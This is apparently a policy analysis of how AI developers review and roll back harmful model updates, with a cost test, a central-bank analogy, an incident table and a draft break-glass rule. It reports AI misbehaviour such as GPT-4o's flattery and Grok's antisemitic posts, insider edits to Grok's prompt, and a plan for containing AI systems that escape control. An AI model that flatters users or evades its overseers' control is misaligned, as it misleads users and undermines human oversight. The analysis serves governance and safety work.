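| EU: high-risk corrective action (from December 2027) | Provider | Immediate action, then a report | 2 to 15 days | The duty to act immediately | Restorations and other repairs |
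| EU code: general-purpose models | Developer | Assessment before some changes, incident report after | First report in 2 to 15 days | None needed for a rollback | Both, if they raise serious risks |

### Whether any rule delays a withdrawal

None of these rules requires a developer to get permission before withdrawing a harmful update. In June 2025, OpenAI began rolling back a version of its o4-mini model, released less than a week earlier to improve the length of answers, after automated monitoring detected more answers with flagged content. It announced the rollback as it was happening, with no notice period. It does give notice before retiring an old model. In May 2026, it gave ChatGPT users 30 days' notice of the end of GPT-4.5 and 90 days' notice for o3.

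Once the EU's high-risk rules take effect, a provider investigating a serious incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This requirement is meant to preserve evidence. A provider that wants to overwrite a faulty version may therefore have to notify the authorities first. It doesn't have to wait for a reply, and it can switch the system off without altering it, so the delay should be short if the provider keeps a copy of the faulty version.

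Delay is more likely when a developer wants to replace what it withdrew with something new. OpenAI's stage reviews, the EU code and the rule on substantial modification can all require work before the replacement is released. Anthropic had to satisfy the US government before it could restore Fable 5, but that requirement came from an order to one company, not a standing rule about model changes.

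### What stops a quiet amendment

OpenAI and Anthropic can't easily amend their published documents in secret, because people compare the versions. OpenAI similarly argues that published rules like its Model Spec constrain change, because every change has to be explicit. It also promises never to use system messages in its own products, such as ChatGPT, to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity. According to thezvi, the October revision left this and the Spec's other "red-line" commitments unchanged.

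The EU code goes further than the American laws. Under the code, developers' safety reports to the Commission's AI Office should include the principles a model is meant to follow, the subjects it is meant to refuse to discuss and the contents of its system prompt. Of the rules in the table, this comes closest to legal supervision of a specification. But developers need to update the report only when the model's risks change materially or a periodic review requires it, so a small edit could go unreported for months.

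California's SB 53 contains much less about specifications. OpenAI could rewrite its approach to flattery without changing its catastrophic-risk framework, so the 30-day rule would not apply. The law does forbid false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, which gives some protection against a company secretly ignoring it. Another California law, SB 243, requires companies that run companion chatbots to keep a protocol against content that encourages suicide and to publish its details. If that law covers a chatbot, its developer can't simply drop the protocol.

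Changes to a model's behavior are harder to trace than changes to documents. In January 2026 OpenAI announced a new system prompt that made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, but its two-sentence notice didn't include the prompt, whereas xAI publishes Grok's prompt. On January 10 OpenAI also reduced how long another model thought before answering, and by mistake lowered a setting for users who wanted extended thinking. It fixed the mistake 25 days later, on February 4, and the note explaining both changes has the same date.

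Outside programmers can choose the model name "chat-latest", which always points to the newest model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) recorded another switch of the model behind that name on November 24, but the entry did not describe what would be different. OpenAI recommends its GPT-6.2 models for finished products, which is sensible advice for anyone who needs predictable behavior.

Insiders can also change a model secretly, as happened at xAI in 2025. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate AI research, companies guard against unauthorized changes to models and have controls strong enough to stop even their chief executives from getting around the rules on internal use. But this is advice for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following such advice on its own.

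The second half of the hypothesis is therefore too broad. Companies have rules, some of them strict, against quietly amending their documents, but they have far fewer against effectively changing the specification through a prompt or training while leaving the document alone.

### The allegation in *Raine v. OpenAI*

The most serious public claim about a weakened specification is in a lawsuit against OpenAI. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in a San Francisco court that August. In October they amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had deliberately relaxed its rules on suicide before their son's death.

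According to the parents, ChatGPT's earlier guidelines told it to refuse conversations about self-harm. In May 2024, the first Model Spec instructed it not to end or change such a conversation, but to let users feel heard and encourage them to seek help. In February 2025, they say, OpenAI moved suicide and self-harm from its list of prohibited content to a section about taking care in risky situations. The parents allege that the company made these changes to keep people talking to ChatGPT.

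The first change didn't clearly weaken the policy, because a model that abruptly refuses to talk may leave a desperate person more alone, and the new text also called for crisis resources. The second is harder to defend if it turned a firm prohibition into a matter of judgment. OpenAI published both texts, but no rule required it to give reasons or consult anyone outside the company.

The parents would also have to show that the Spec's wording affected the conversations. Training can lag behind the Spec, so an edit in February 2025 may or may not have affected what GPT-4o told their son by April. OpenAI's training records could be better evidence of this than the two versions of the Spec.

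OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 answer to the court. It said that Adam had broken its terms of use and got around its safeguards, that he had been at risk long before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Those referrals are evidence that some safeguards worked, but they don't explain why OpenAI changed its rules.

OpenAI tightened the Spec while the case was under way. On October 27 it extended the self-harm section to cover signs of delusions and mania, and discouraged language that could make users emotionally dependent on the model. In December it added principles for users aged 13 to 17, which forbid role-play that includes self-harm and require the model to involve trusted adults when it sees a credible risk. The lawsuit may have hastened these changes, although OpenAI had begun retraining how GPT-5 responds to users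 in distress before the parents amended their complaint.

The family has asked for a jury trial. When OpenAI filed its answer, no court had ruled on whether the company weakened the rules or why.

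## When waiting for sign-off is worth its cost

OpenAI and Anthropic need no outside permission to withdraw a harmful update. Some other changes need approval, such as a new rule in OpenAI's Model Spec. If the rule would prevent some harm, that harm continues while staff wait for approval. The wait can still be worthwhile if it prevents a worse mistake.

### What a required wait protects

A required wait protects people who rely on a model as it is. A business that has built a customer service program on a model needs time to check how a new version answers customers. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening may want to know that its personality is about to change. OpenAI gave users no such time when it first removed GPT-4o, and neither did Replika when it changed its companions so that they no longer returned affection.

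Waiting also gives people time to object before a company changes a model under commercial or political pressure. In July 2025, the public learned about Grok's new instructions on politically incorrect claims only after xAI had added them. With a week's notice, employees and journalists could have objected first. Elon Musk could still have waited a week and gone ahead, so notice helps most when someone other than the owner has a say in the decision.

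Reviewers can also use the time to find mistakes, as Compound's voters did with the first proposal to stop the overpayments. But an equally long review had missed the error that caused the overpayments, so extra days help only if someone competent uses them to check for mistakes.

### Why a specification needs later correction

The people who write a specification can't finish reviewing it before launch, because they can't foresee every situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why by comparing the goals that developers set for an AI system with a contract between an employer and a worker. A complete contract would state what the worker earns for every action in every possible situation. Economists and lawyers have long considered such contracts usually impossible, because people can't think of everything, writing down what they do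 think of is expensive, and a court can't verify some of the things that matter. For example, an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas for $200 looks complete, but it doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield called errors in reward functions, the formulas that score an AI system's behavior during training, "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Their reasoning seems to apply at least as well to a specification in ordinary language, which is even more like a contract.

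Some gaps are deliberate. Two companies that expect to know more in a year may leave a question open in a contract and plan to renegotiate. A developer can likewise launch a model with a general rule and make it more precise after seeing how people use the model. Until then, the rule may be wrong while people are using the model, so the developer has to weigh that risk against what it would learn by delaying the release.

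Workers fill many gaps in their contracts with common sense. A person hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase that is in the way, even though the contract doesn't mention vases. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over. Staff who repair a model in an emergency can often use common sense to fill gaps in the specification, because everybody agrees on what its writers would have wanted.

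They can't always do that, though. Suppose the boxes contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need, and the quickest route would break the vase. Most people would sacrifice the vase. But if the patients consider it sacred and believe that breaking it will make them sicker, sensible people may disagree. A review is worth much more then, because whoever changes the rule is settling a dispute about values.

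Renegotiating a contract also requires the other side's agreement, so that side can hold out for a better deal. AI developers today can change a rule without bargaining with their models or users. They can therefore correct mistakes quickly, but users have no say unless the developer or the law gives them one.

### A test for a single change

A developer can decide whether a correction should wait for review by comparing the harm from the delay with the harm the review is likely to prevent.

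- Waiting costs **p × h × d**. Here p is the chance that the alarm is right, h is the harm per day if it is right, and d is the number of days the review takes.
- Waiting saves **(q₀ − q₁) × K**. Here q₀ is the chance of making a bad change without review, q₁ is the chance of making one after review, and K is the harm a bad change would do.

If the first product is larger, the developer should act first and review later.

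The numbers in this example are invented. A chatbot has started giving dangerous advice about medicines. The developer is 90% sure that the reports are right, and if they are, the model does 100 units of harm a day. A unit can be anything, such as one person taking the wrong dose, as long as both products use the same one. The expected harm during a seven-day review is then 0.9 × 100 × 7 = 630 units.

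The developer could return to last month's version, which has already passed review. Another review would lower the chance of a bad rollback by only two percentage points, and a bad rollback would do 1,000 units of harm, perhaps by undoing a security fix. Waiting would prevent an expected 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 units of harm, far less than 630, so the developer should roll back immediately.

Suppose the developer instead wants to add a rule to the specification that the model must never discuss doses. Nobody has tested the rule, it would shape later models too, and nurses and people caring for relatives would lose information they use. If a review lowers the chance of a bad rule by 30 percentage points, and a bad rule would do 5,000 units of harm, waiting prevents an expected 0.3 × 5,000 = 1,500 units of harm. That is more than 630, so the developer should wait.

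Dividing each saving by the 90 units lost per day of waiting gives the longest review worth waiting for. For the rollback, this is 20 ÷ 90 = 0.22 days, or about 5 hours. For the new rule, it is 1,500 ÷ 90, or about 17 days. The developer may as well ask a colleague who can check the rollback in an hour, but shouldn't delay even the new rule for a committee that needs a month.

Weak evidence can be enough to justify a rollback. Even if the developer were only 30% sure of the reports, reviewing the rollback would be worthwhile only if it took no more than 16 hours. More severe harm can also change whether a new rule should wait for approval. If the harm were 1,000 units a day instead of 100, and the developer were again 90% sure, waiting more than about 40 hours for approval of the new rule would do more harm than it prevented.

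### Estimating the numbers

The estimates often come from people who want a change or want to prevent one. An engineer with a fix ready may exaggerate the daily harm, and a manager who launched the faulty feature may play it down. They only have to agree on whether the review would take longer than the break-even time, not on exact figures. In the rollback example, acting first would still be right even if the estimated harm from waiting were 30 times too high.

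If a fault seriously hurt only one in ten million of OpenAI's 500 million weekly users each week, it would still hurt about seven people a day. But h should include only the harm that the correction would stop. OpenAI's emergency prompt reduced GPT-4o's flattery without eliminating it, so delaying the prompt by a day would have caused less than the full harm of a day's flattery.

How long a review will take can be as uncertain as the harm. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* pointed out that US government approval of the most advanced models has no set process, so Anthropic could not reliably predict whether approval of a fix for Fable 5 would take three days or thirty.

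During the wait to fix Compound's bug, users wrongly claimed at least $22 million. If a bad repair could have lost the nearly $150 million that the original error put at risk, the wait was worthwhile only if it made a bad repair about 15 percentage points less likely, or more if the wrongful claims exceeded $22 million. Reviewing new code might achieve that, although the voters had just missed the original error. Pausing payments would have needed much less review, because a pause can't overpay anyone.

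### Rolling back first

A developer can often avoid both a week of harm and an unreviewed rule by rolling back at once and reviewing the new rule while people use the old version. In the medicine example, the rollback adds an expected 20 units of harm, compared with 630 for leaving the faulty version in place during the review and 1,500 for adopting the new rule without review. Users may lose some improvements, but they can usually manage without those for a few weeks.

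Sometimes a developer has no suitable version to return to. Fable 5 had been public for three days when the government restricted it, so Anthropic had no earlier, proven version of the same model. A developer in that position may be able to switch off a feature or restrict some users instead. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told AI companies to consider whether they need controls for checking users' nationality. With such controls, Anthropic could perhaps have kept the model available to customers the order didn't cover.

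A rollback can also bring back an old danger, such as a security hole that the faulty update had closed. Some problems didn't come from an update, so a rollback can't fix them. When doctors learned that Fosamax might cause unusual fractures, Merck had no earlier label with a suitable warning and had to write a new one.

An emergency amendment may then be justified, provided that people can undo it and that reviewers examine it soon. Suppose a bad dose rule does its 5,000 units of harm at 100 units a day over 50 days, because nobody would normally notice the problem sooner. If the developer adopts the rule now and reviewers reject it after seven days, it does only 700 units of harm. Waiting then prevents an expected 0.3 × 700 = 210 units of harm, less than the 630 units lost through the delay, so the developer should act before the review.

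That result depends on the reviewers doing their work. If a developer neglects a temporary rule, as US agencies often neglected regulations they had issued without notice, the harm from a bad rule rises back to 5,000 units and waiting was the better choice.

### Lohmann's central bank

Economists have studied a similar conflict between firm rules and flexibility in central banking. A government that controls inflation directly is tempted to let prices rise faster than people expect, because this briefly increases output and employment. Workers and companies learn to expect the higher inflation and raise wages and prices in advance. The country ends up with higher inflation and no lasting gain in jobs. The government can avoid this by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, but such a banker does too little to support the economy in a severe slump.

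In 1992 the economist Susanne Lohmann modeled a government that appoints a strict central banker but can override the banker's decision at a cost. In practice, the cost might be political embarrassment or a difficult legal procedure. Events in the model happen in this order:

1. The government chooses how strict the banker will be and fixes the cost of an override.
2. Workers and companies set wages according to the inflation they expect.
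3. A shock hits the economy.
4. The banker chooses a rate of inflation.
5. The government accepts the choice, or pays the cost and makes its own.

If the shock is small, an override would hurt the government more than it helped, so the banker can ignore the threat. If it is above a certain threshold, an override would be worthwhile, so the banker allows just enough inflation (or, in a boom, just enough of a fall in prices) for the government to accept the decision without overriding it.

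A simplified version with invented numbers shows why this can work better than either extreme. Let output, measured as a percentage above or below normal, be

y = π − πᵉ − u,

where π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected and u is the shock. Society's loss is π² + (y − 1)². In other words, people want stable prices and would like output to be 1% above normal. There is no shock in 90% of years, a severe slump (u = 5) in 5%, and a boom (u = −5) in the other 5%. The strict banker in the table cares only about keeping inflation at zero.

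| Arrangement | Loss in a normal year | Loss in a slump | Loss in a boom | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation always zero | 1.0 | 36.0 | 16.0 | 3.50 |
| Government free to choose | 2.0 | 24.5 | 4.5 | 3.25 |
| Strict banker, override costs 2 | 1.1 | 20.3 | 9.8 | 2.50 |

When the government is free to choose, people expect 1% inflation and get it even in normal years. When overriding the banker carries a penalty of 2, the government would gain only about 0.55 from doing so in a normal year, so the banker keeps inflation at zero. In a slump the government would gain about 18, so the banker allows inflation of about 2%. With no penalty, the government would always get its way, as in the second row. If the penalty were prohibitively large, inflation would always be zero, as in the first.

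Lohmann showed more generally that a government able to choose both the banker's strictness and the penalty for overriding the banker does best with a penalty that is above zero but not prohibitive. Some countries have comparable rules. New Zealand's government can override its central bank in an economic crisis, and the British Treasury can instruct the Bank of England in extreme circumstances.

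### Where the comparison with a developer fails

Normal sign-off at an AI company is somewhat like Lohmann's strict banker, and a break-glass exception is like the power to override the banker. Having to justify every emergency change to an independent reviewer would make the exception a burden to use. Without that burden, staff may skip review for ordinary work, much as CrowdStrike sent routine updates through a channel built for urgent ones. But if there is no way to skip review, a company can be left waiting to deploy a repair it has already written, as Compound was for a week.

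Everyone in Lohmann's model can see how large the shock is, but in a real emergency people may disagree about whether there is an emergency at all, as Anthropic and the government did over Fable 5. Making an override harder doesn't resolve that disagreement, and it may discourage a cautious employee from acting on a warning that later turns out to be right.

The government in the model also can't lower the cost after choosing it. A company's executives usually can, by changing the procedure or exempting themselves from it. The cost restrains them only if someone they don't control can enforce the procedure.

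Inflation is also a single number that a central banker can raise by half a point, whereas a specification contains many rules, so someone could use an emergency involving one rule to rewrite another. A penalty for overriding the rules may not stop someone with enough to gain, and Beanstalk's attacker would presumably have paid a very high fee. An emergency power therefore needs limits on what people may change, as well as a penalty for using it.

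Finally, the central banker avoids an override by giving way as soon as the shock arrives, but an approval committee's members may be asleep when a model starts misbehaving. A developer therefore has to expect that staff will sometimes use the exception.

### How long the corrections took

The table divides each case into detection, decision, approval and execution. "None reported" means nobody has publicly described a wait for approval, though there may have been one.

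| Case | Detection | Decision | Approval | Execution | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phenergan warning | First known amputation in 1967 | Unknown | 8 years for the 1988 wording, which the FDA didn't adopt | Never happened | Amendment |
| Fosamax warning | Evidence grew after 1995 | Merck applied in 2008 | Unknown part of 3 years | Unknown | Amendment |
| Compound overpayments, 2021 | Hours | Hours for a stopgap, about 3 days for the repair | At least 7 days | Unknown | Restoration |
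| US vaccination rule for health staff | Unknown | About 2 months, including drafting | Prior public comment skipped | Unknown | Amendment |
| Beanstalk theft, 2022 | Too late | No correction in time | 1 day for the malicious proposal | One transaction | Malicious amendment |
| Compound frozen market, 2022 | About 1 hour, with decision | Included in detection | About 7 days | Unknown | Restoration |
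| Replika's partial return, 2023 | Unknown part of 7 weeks | Unknown part of 7 weeks | None reported | Unknown | Restoration for existing users |
| CrowdStrike crash, 2024 | Part of 78 minutes | Part of 78 minutes | None reported | Withdrawn within the 78 minutes, 97% of sensors back in 5 days | Restoration |
| Grok's ignored sources, February 2025 | Unknown | Immediate, according to xAI | None reported | Unknown | Restoration |
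| GPT-4o flattery, April 2025 | About 3 days, partly overlapping with decision | Hours or longer | None reported | About 24 hours | Restoration |
| Grok on South Africa, May 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | None reported | Unknown | Restoration |
| o4-mini, June 2025 | Less than a week, with decision | Included in detection | None reported | Unknown | Restoration |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | Part of 16 hours | Probably at least 3 of the 16 hours | None reported | Unknown | Shutdown, then restoration |
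| GPT-4o's return, August 2025 | Hours | Days | None reported | Unknown | Restoration |
| OpenAI's thinking setting, January 2026 | Unknown part of 25 days | Unknown part of 25 days | None reported | Unknown | Restoration |
| Grok's sexualized images, January 2026 | About 2 days, by outsiders | Up to 14 days, including engineering | None reported | Unknown | Restoration, plus a broader ban |
| Claude Code, less thinking, March 2026 | Unknown | Much of 34 days | None reported | Unknown | Restoration |
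| Claude Code, deleted reasoning, March 2026 | More than a week of the 15 days | Unknown | None reported | Unknown | Restoration |
| Claude Code, length limit, April 2026 | Nearly all of about 4 days | Immediate, according to Anthropic | None reported | Unknown | Restoration |
| Fable 5's suspension, June 2026 | Unknown | Same day | None needed from other departments | Hours | Access removed |
| Fable 5's return, July 2026 | Unknown | Unknown part of 18 days | Unknown part of 18 days | 1 day | Restoration, with some extra blocking |

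Waiting for approval clearly held up a finished correction in the two Compound cases and probably delayed the drug warnings. It may also have held up Fable 5. In each case, the people who had prepared the correction couldn't approve it themselves. Where an AI company could act alone, the known delays came mostly from the time it took to notice the problem or decide what to do.

All the AI repairs in the table were entirely or mainly restorations, which are least likely to justify a long review. So they give little direct evidence about how long a developer should review an amendment. The Beanstalk theft and the edit that preceded Grok's antisemitic posts are better evidence that unreviewed amendments can be dangerous, but neither shows how much review would have been enough.

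### Carelessness before launch

A developer that can roll back within hours may be tempted to test less before launch. OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts, and didn't announce the update because it expected the effects to be subtle. OpenAI also wrote that its tests would sometimes lag behind what it learned from real use, and that it would keep fixing such problems quickly. That is realistic, but it means users do some of the testing without having agreed to it.

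The episode is weak evidence for the objection, because nothing in OpenAI's account shows that the possibility of a rollback influenced the launch. OpenAI also responded with a stricter review before launch, which is evidence against the objection.

If fast rollback makes a developer more careless about releases, whether users still benefit depends on when the harm happens. Suppose a faulty release does 100 units of harm a day, and the developer shortens the time to rollback from ten days to one. Each faulty release then does 100 units of harm instead of 1,000, so the developer could release up to ten times as many without leaving users worse off. But if 900 of the 1,000 units come in the first hour, a rollback after a day can save at most 100, and an increase of about 11% in faulty releases would cancel the gain. CrowdStrike's faulty update was closer to the second case, because it crashed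 millions of machines before the company withdrew it.

Rewarding staff for quick rollbacks could encourage them to neglect careful testing before a release. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a similar finding from the economics of pay, that teachers paid according to test scores may neglect creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. CrowdStrike would have scored very well on rollback speed because it withdrew its faulty update in 78 minutes. Counting the total harm from each faulty release would measure performance more accurately.

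The DORA surveys are somewhat reassuring because they didn't link lighter approval to more failures. In any case, slower rollback would be a poor way to encourage care, because users would suffer longer for the developer's mistake. A stricter review before launch puts more of the burden on the developer.

### Failures that stay hidden

The published cases overrepresent obvious failures. Simon Willison thought the most notable thing about OpenAI's first explanation of the flattery was that the company had published it on its news site. The bug was already a big story, and several journalists had contacted him about it. A model that became slightly worse at advising people about debt might attract no such attention and stay in use for months. The detection times in the table are therefore probably shorter than those for AI faults in general.

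Successful reviews are even less visible. Suppose reviewers examine 100 proposed changes, stop five harmful ones and delay two urgent repairs. Reporters may write about the two delays, but they have nothing to report about the five harmful changes, which never reached a user. This makes review look less useful than it is. Companies also seldom disclose how long a repair waited for internal sign-off, so some harmful delays are invisible too, and outsiders can't tell whether the unreported benefits of review are larger than the unreported harms.

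The answer matters most for amendments, where the test depends on how often reviewers catch a bad change. OpenAI's public log of its Model Spec lists adopted edits, but outsiders would also need to know which proposals reviewers rejected and how long each one waited. A developer with those records could estimate q₀ − q₁ from its own history.

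## How a break-glass exception could be designed

Even without such records, a developer can be confident that some repairs shouldn't wait, such as returning to last month's version when the current one gives dangerous advice. A break-glass exception lets staff make those repairs at once. Most published plans for AI emergencies are about acting quickly, and few address the risk that someone will use emergency powers for another purpose.

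### What existing proposals cover

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) adapts a routine that computer security teams already used: prepare, monitor, act, recover. In one of its invented scenarios, a model starts giving unrelated answers at about 1 a.m. Once users have marked more than 3% of answers unsatisfactory, software automatically cuts off everyone except a few essential customers. By 5 a.m. the security team concludes that someone hacked the system. The chief executive is asleep, so the team's leader checks the written plan and shuts the model down without asking anyone else.

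That plan saves hours, but it leaves one person in charge at night. O'Brien and colleagues want companies to spell out who may order a correction, so that corrections happen when needed and not otherwise. They say that how to divide that authority is outside the scope of their paper.

Later work has mostly kept the focus on speed. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 experts and industry leaders ranked emergency playbooks third among the most cost-effective measures. The playbooks would cover returning to known-safe versions and give people clear authority to take disruptive steps, but the section on incident response doesn't discuss how to prevent misuse of that authority. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that China's September 2025 guidelines sort incidents into ten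 categories and four levels of severity. Companies are supposed to assess their own response after an emergency. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates countries on four measures of readiness: emergency plans, coordination between agencies, exercises and reviews after incidents.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes a plan for responding to AI systems that have escaped human control. It recommends automatic "circuit-breakers" for accidents, like those that halt trading on a stock exchange, and deliberate, escalating steps if the system is hostile. Requiring high-level authorization for those steps gives some protection against misuse, but the plan is mainly about containing the system.

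*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) is the proposal that deals most directly with abuse. It would create a government unit to watch for risks across the AI industry, and it acknowledges that the state could abuse the unit's power to demand reports. Its safeguards include limits on what the information can be used for, oversight boards and sunset clauses, which end a power on a set date. However, these safeguards restrain officials rather than a company repairing its own model.

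Two other proposals have useful elements. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), a study of security incidents involving AI agents, recommends that named people record each decision and test a correction before an agent resumes work. These records make abuse easier to trace, but the same team investigates the incident and approves the restart. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (2025) sets out who may override the software that runs power, buildings and traffic, what evidence they need and which safe state the system returns to.

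In an earlier version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to prepare for severe jailbreaks, "including restricting access in safety emergencies that cannot otherwise be mitigated", and to run exercises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored this part of the policy at 50%, partly because Anthropic was describing procedures it would develop later.

### A draft rule

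A chatbot developer could combine these pieces in a rule like the one below. The numbers are invented.

1. Staff may use the exception when the model crosses a limit set in advance, or when they can reproduce behavior that violates a passage of the specification they can name.
2. They may restore a reviewed version, disable a feature, restrict access, or tighten a filter or prompt against something the specification already forbids.
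3. They may not amend the specification. They may not loosen a safeguard either, unless the safeguard is itself at fault and they are restoring its last reviewed version.
4. Two people on a duty list must agree, and one must work outside the product team. Either may switch a feature off alone for up to two hours.
5. Permission to skip normal approval ends after 14 days.
6. By then, reviewers who took no part in the decision must confirm, alter or reverse the change.
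7. Within three days, the company publishes what it changed, when and why. It may hold back details that would help an attacker until the repair is complete.
8. A fourth use within three months forces a review of the normal approval process.
9. Everyone on the duty list rehearses twice a year.

### The trigger and the permitted actions

If the trigger is defined in advance, staff don't have to argue about whether they face an emergency. The best example is OpenAI's rollback of o4-mini, which began with an automated alert.

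A numerical limit catches only the faults that someone thought to measure. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in April 2025, and many people liked the flattering answers, so a 3% limit on unsatisfactory answers would probably not have flagged the problem. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that people also be able to trigger a correction by hand. They warn against setting limits too low, since staff who get many false alarms start to ignore them.

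The closed list of actions prevents people from using a crisis to justify any change they want. At Beanstalk, by contrast, an emergency proposal could empty the treasury. Software can enforce part of the list using hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a version's files that change if someone alters even one character. Lonkar recommends recording the hashes of the old and new versions when an operator tries out an update to an agent. A developer could go further and make its release software refuse any emergency rollback to a version whose hash isn't on a list of reviewed versions.

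The company has to maintain its list of rollback versions. If it retires a version because of a fault, it should take that version off the list. Grok's antisemitic posts came partly from retired instructions that xAI had accidentally brought back. If an older model lacks a recent security fix, staff would have to keep the newer filter running in front of it.

The ban on amendments keeps a few people from using an emergency to change a model's purpose. Its drawback is that, under the cost test, adopting a new rule before review is sometimes the better choice. A temporary restriction is often enough in those cases. If a model gives dangerous advice about medicines, the company could block questions about doses while it writes a better rule. That block is in substance an amendment while it lasts. It is tolerable only because it ends soon, and the company shouldn't train later models on it.

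The ban on loosening safeguards follows the one-way rule for drug labels. The ban has an exception for safeguards that themselves cause harm, such as a new filter that stops a model from giving the emergency number to someone who has taken an overdose.

### The cost of a tighter filter

A tighter filter can cause harm, which staff under pressure may overlook. Fable 5's new classifier, for example, interrupted ordinary programming work. Suppose a faulty model harms 100 people a day with bad advice about doses, and a filter would prevent 80 of those cases. If the filter also blocked 50,000 harmless questions a day, and one in a thousand of the people who asked them was harmed by not getting an answer, it would cause 50 injuries a day while preventing 80. If it blocked 100,000 harmless questions, it would cause 100 injuries, more than it prevented.

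Staff should choose a rollback over a filter when a good earlier version exists. When there is none, they can test the filter on a fixed set of ordinary requests before switching it on, which may take only minutes, and test it again on real traffic the next day. They can also exempt some customers from the restriction. O'Brien and colleagues suggest listing in advance the users, such as emergency services, who would keep their access.

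### Two people

Requiring two people guards against a single employee who is mistaken or dishonest, like the one who told Grok to ignore sources naming Musk or Trump. The second person should come from outside the product team because the team may want to keep its feature running or may share the misjudgment that caused the fault.

The second person can also be hard to reach at 3 a.m. If each outside approver has a 10% chance of missing a call, a company with one approver will be stuck one time in ten, and a company with three will be stuck one time in a thousand. This assumes that approvers miss calls for unrelated reasons, which would not be true if, for example, they were all at the same conference. Letting either person switch a feature off alone for two hours handles most of the remaining cases. Toyota's Andon cord similarly lets any worker stop the production line.

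The outside approver needs direct access to the model's recent answers, not only a summary from the team that wants the change. Approval is a weak safeguard if the approver can't see what is going wrong. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* makes this point about people who are listed on a form but lack visibility, time to act or a working stop control.

### What should happen when the time runs out

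A temporary measure without an end date can last as long as nobody objects. The order on Fable 5 had no end date. In another scenario in *Deployment Corrections*, a company limits how often people can use a model without setting an end date, then lifts the limit several months later.

The obvious remedy, undoing the change automatically unless reviewers confirm it in time, could restore the problem the change was meant to fix. Gruetzemacher makes the same objection to relaxing containment before the threat is gone, because doing so recreates the original situation.

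Reviewers sometimes miss deadlines. Suppose a developer's reviewers neglect 34% of emergency changes, the rate at which US agencies neglected comments they had invited, and there is a 90% chance that the fault is real and does 100 units of harm a day. If the earlier behavior returns automatically when reviewers miss the deadline, the expected harm is 0.34 × 0.9 × 100 ≈ 31 units a day. If the emergency change stays in force instead, and has a 30% chance of being a mistake that also does 100 units of harm a day, the expected harm is 0.34 × 0.3 × 100 ≈ 10 units a day.

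On these numbers it is safer to leave the change in place, but then the people who made it benefit if the reviewers neglect to rule on it. Forced ratification removes that advantage by blocking any other update to the model until the reviewers have ruled. The change stays in force, but the company's permission to act without approval expires. Reviewers might still approve a bad change just to unblock the next release, so they shouldn't answer to the people waiting for it.

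Automatic return works better for a stopgap. If staff add a line to a prompt while they restore an older model, the line can lapse once the older model is back, because somebody has already reviewed the system in that state.

### Review, records and rehearsal

People who made a decision in a hurry tend to defend it, so others should review it. In the COVID-19 vaccine trials that O'Brien and colleagues cite, the company or an independent safety board could pause a trial when a participant fell ill, and the board then investigated and recommended whether to restart. Regulators made the final decision, which could be slow. AstraZeneca needed approval from five countries to continue one of its trials.

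Reviewers also have to watch for gradual decline. Lonkar shows how it can build up when an operator judges each new version against a baseline and occasionally replaces that baseline. Suppose a new baseline may score up to 2 points below the previous one on a safety test, and the live version up to 3 points below the current baseline. After five replacements, the live version could score 5 × 2 + 3 = 13 points below the original baseline, although every step passed. An emergency version therefore shouldn't become the new baseline until it has been through its own full review, including a comparison with the original. Lonkar proves this limit on the decline mathematically, assuming the test stays the same, but hasn't tried the system on a real agent.

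A public record makes unannounced changes visible, as Grok's published prompt did in July 2025. The record should include file hashes so that an auditor with access to the files can confirm that a restored version is identical to the old one.

Counting uses is meant to show when the exception is becoming routine, as happened with CrowdStrike's fast channel. The count has to allow for chance. If real emergencies arise at random about once a quarter, 26% of quarters will have at least two, but only 2% will have at least four. A high count should have consequences for the approval process and not for staff, who would otherwise avoid using the exception when they need it.

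Rehearsal shows whether the plan works before anyone depends on it. Even a planned rollback can fail, as some did in Qin and colleagues' robot simulations. Lonkar recommends testing the rollback procedure and keeping the old tool versions, along with any steps for converting stored memory, with the old prompt. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said that preparation had cut red tape when the company repaired its Bing chatbot in 2023. He was praising his own company, but large AI developers rarely comment on this question.

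### Emergencies that a company judges for itself

A vague enough specification can justify almost any change. VentureBeat describes Grok's model as meant to be "maximally truth seeking". An xAI employee who thought Grok was hiding the truth about South Africa could have said the May 2025 edit brought it back in line with that goal.

The draft rule blocks that argument for rollbacks, because staff can only restore a version the company has stored and reviewed. But they still have to interpret the specification when they tighten a filter or a prompt. To check their reading, they could show the passage and some of the model's answers to two colleagues who don't know the proposed fix, and ask each separately whether the answers violate the passage. If the colleagues disagree, the change should go through normal review. Staff could restrict access in the meantime if the danger is serious.

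Even this might not have stopped the instruction about Musk and Trump, since its author could have presented it as a measure against misinformation. Blocking true criticism also makes a model more restrictive, so a rule that allows only more restrictive changes would still permit it. The second approver might have noticed whom the instruction protected, and with a public record, outsiders could have noticed too.

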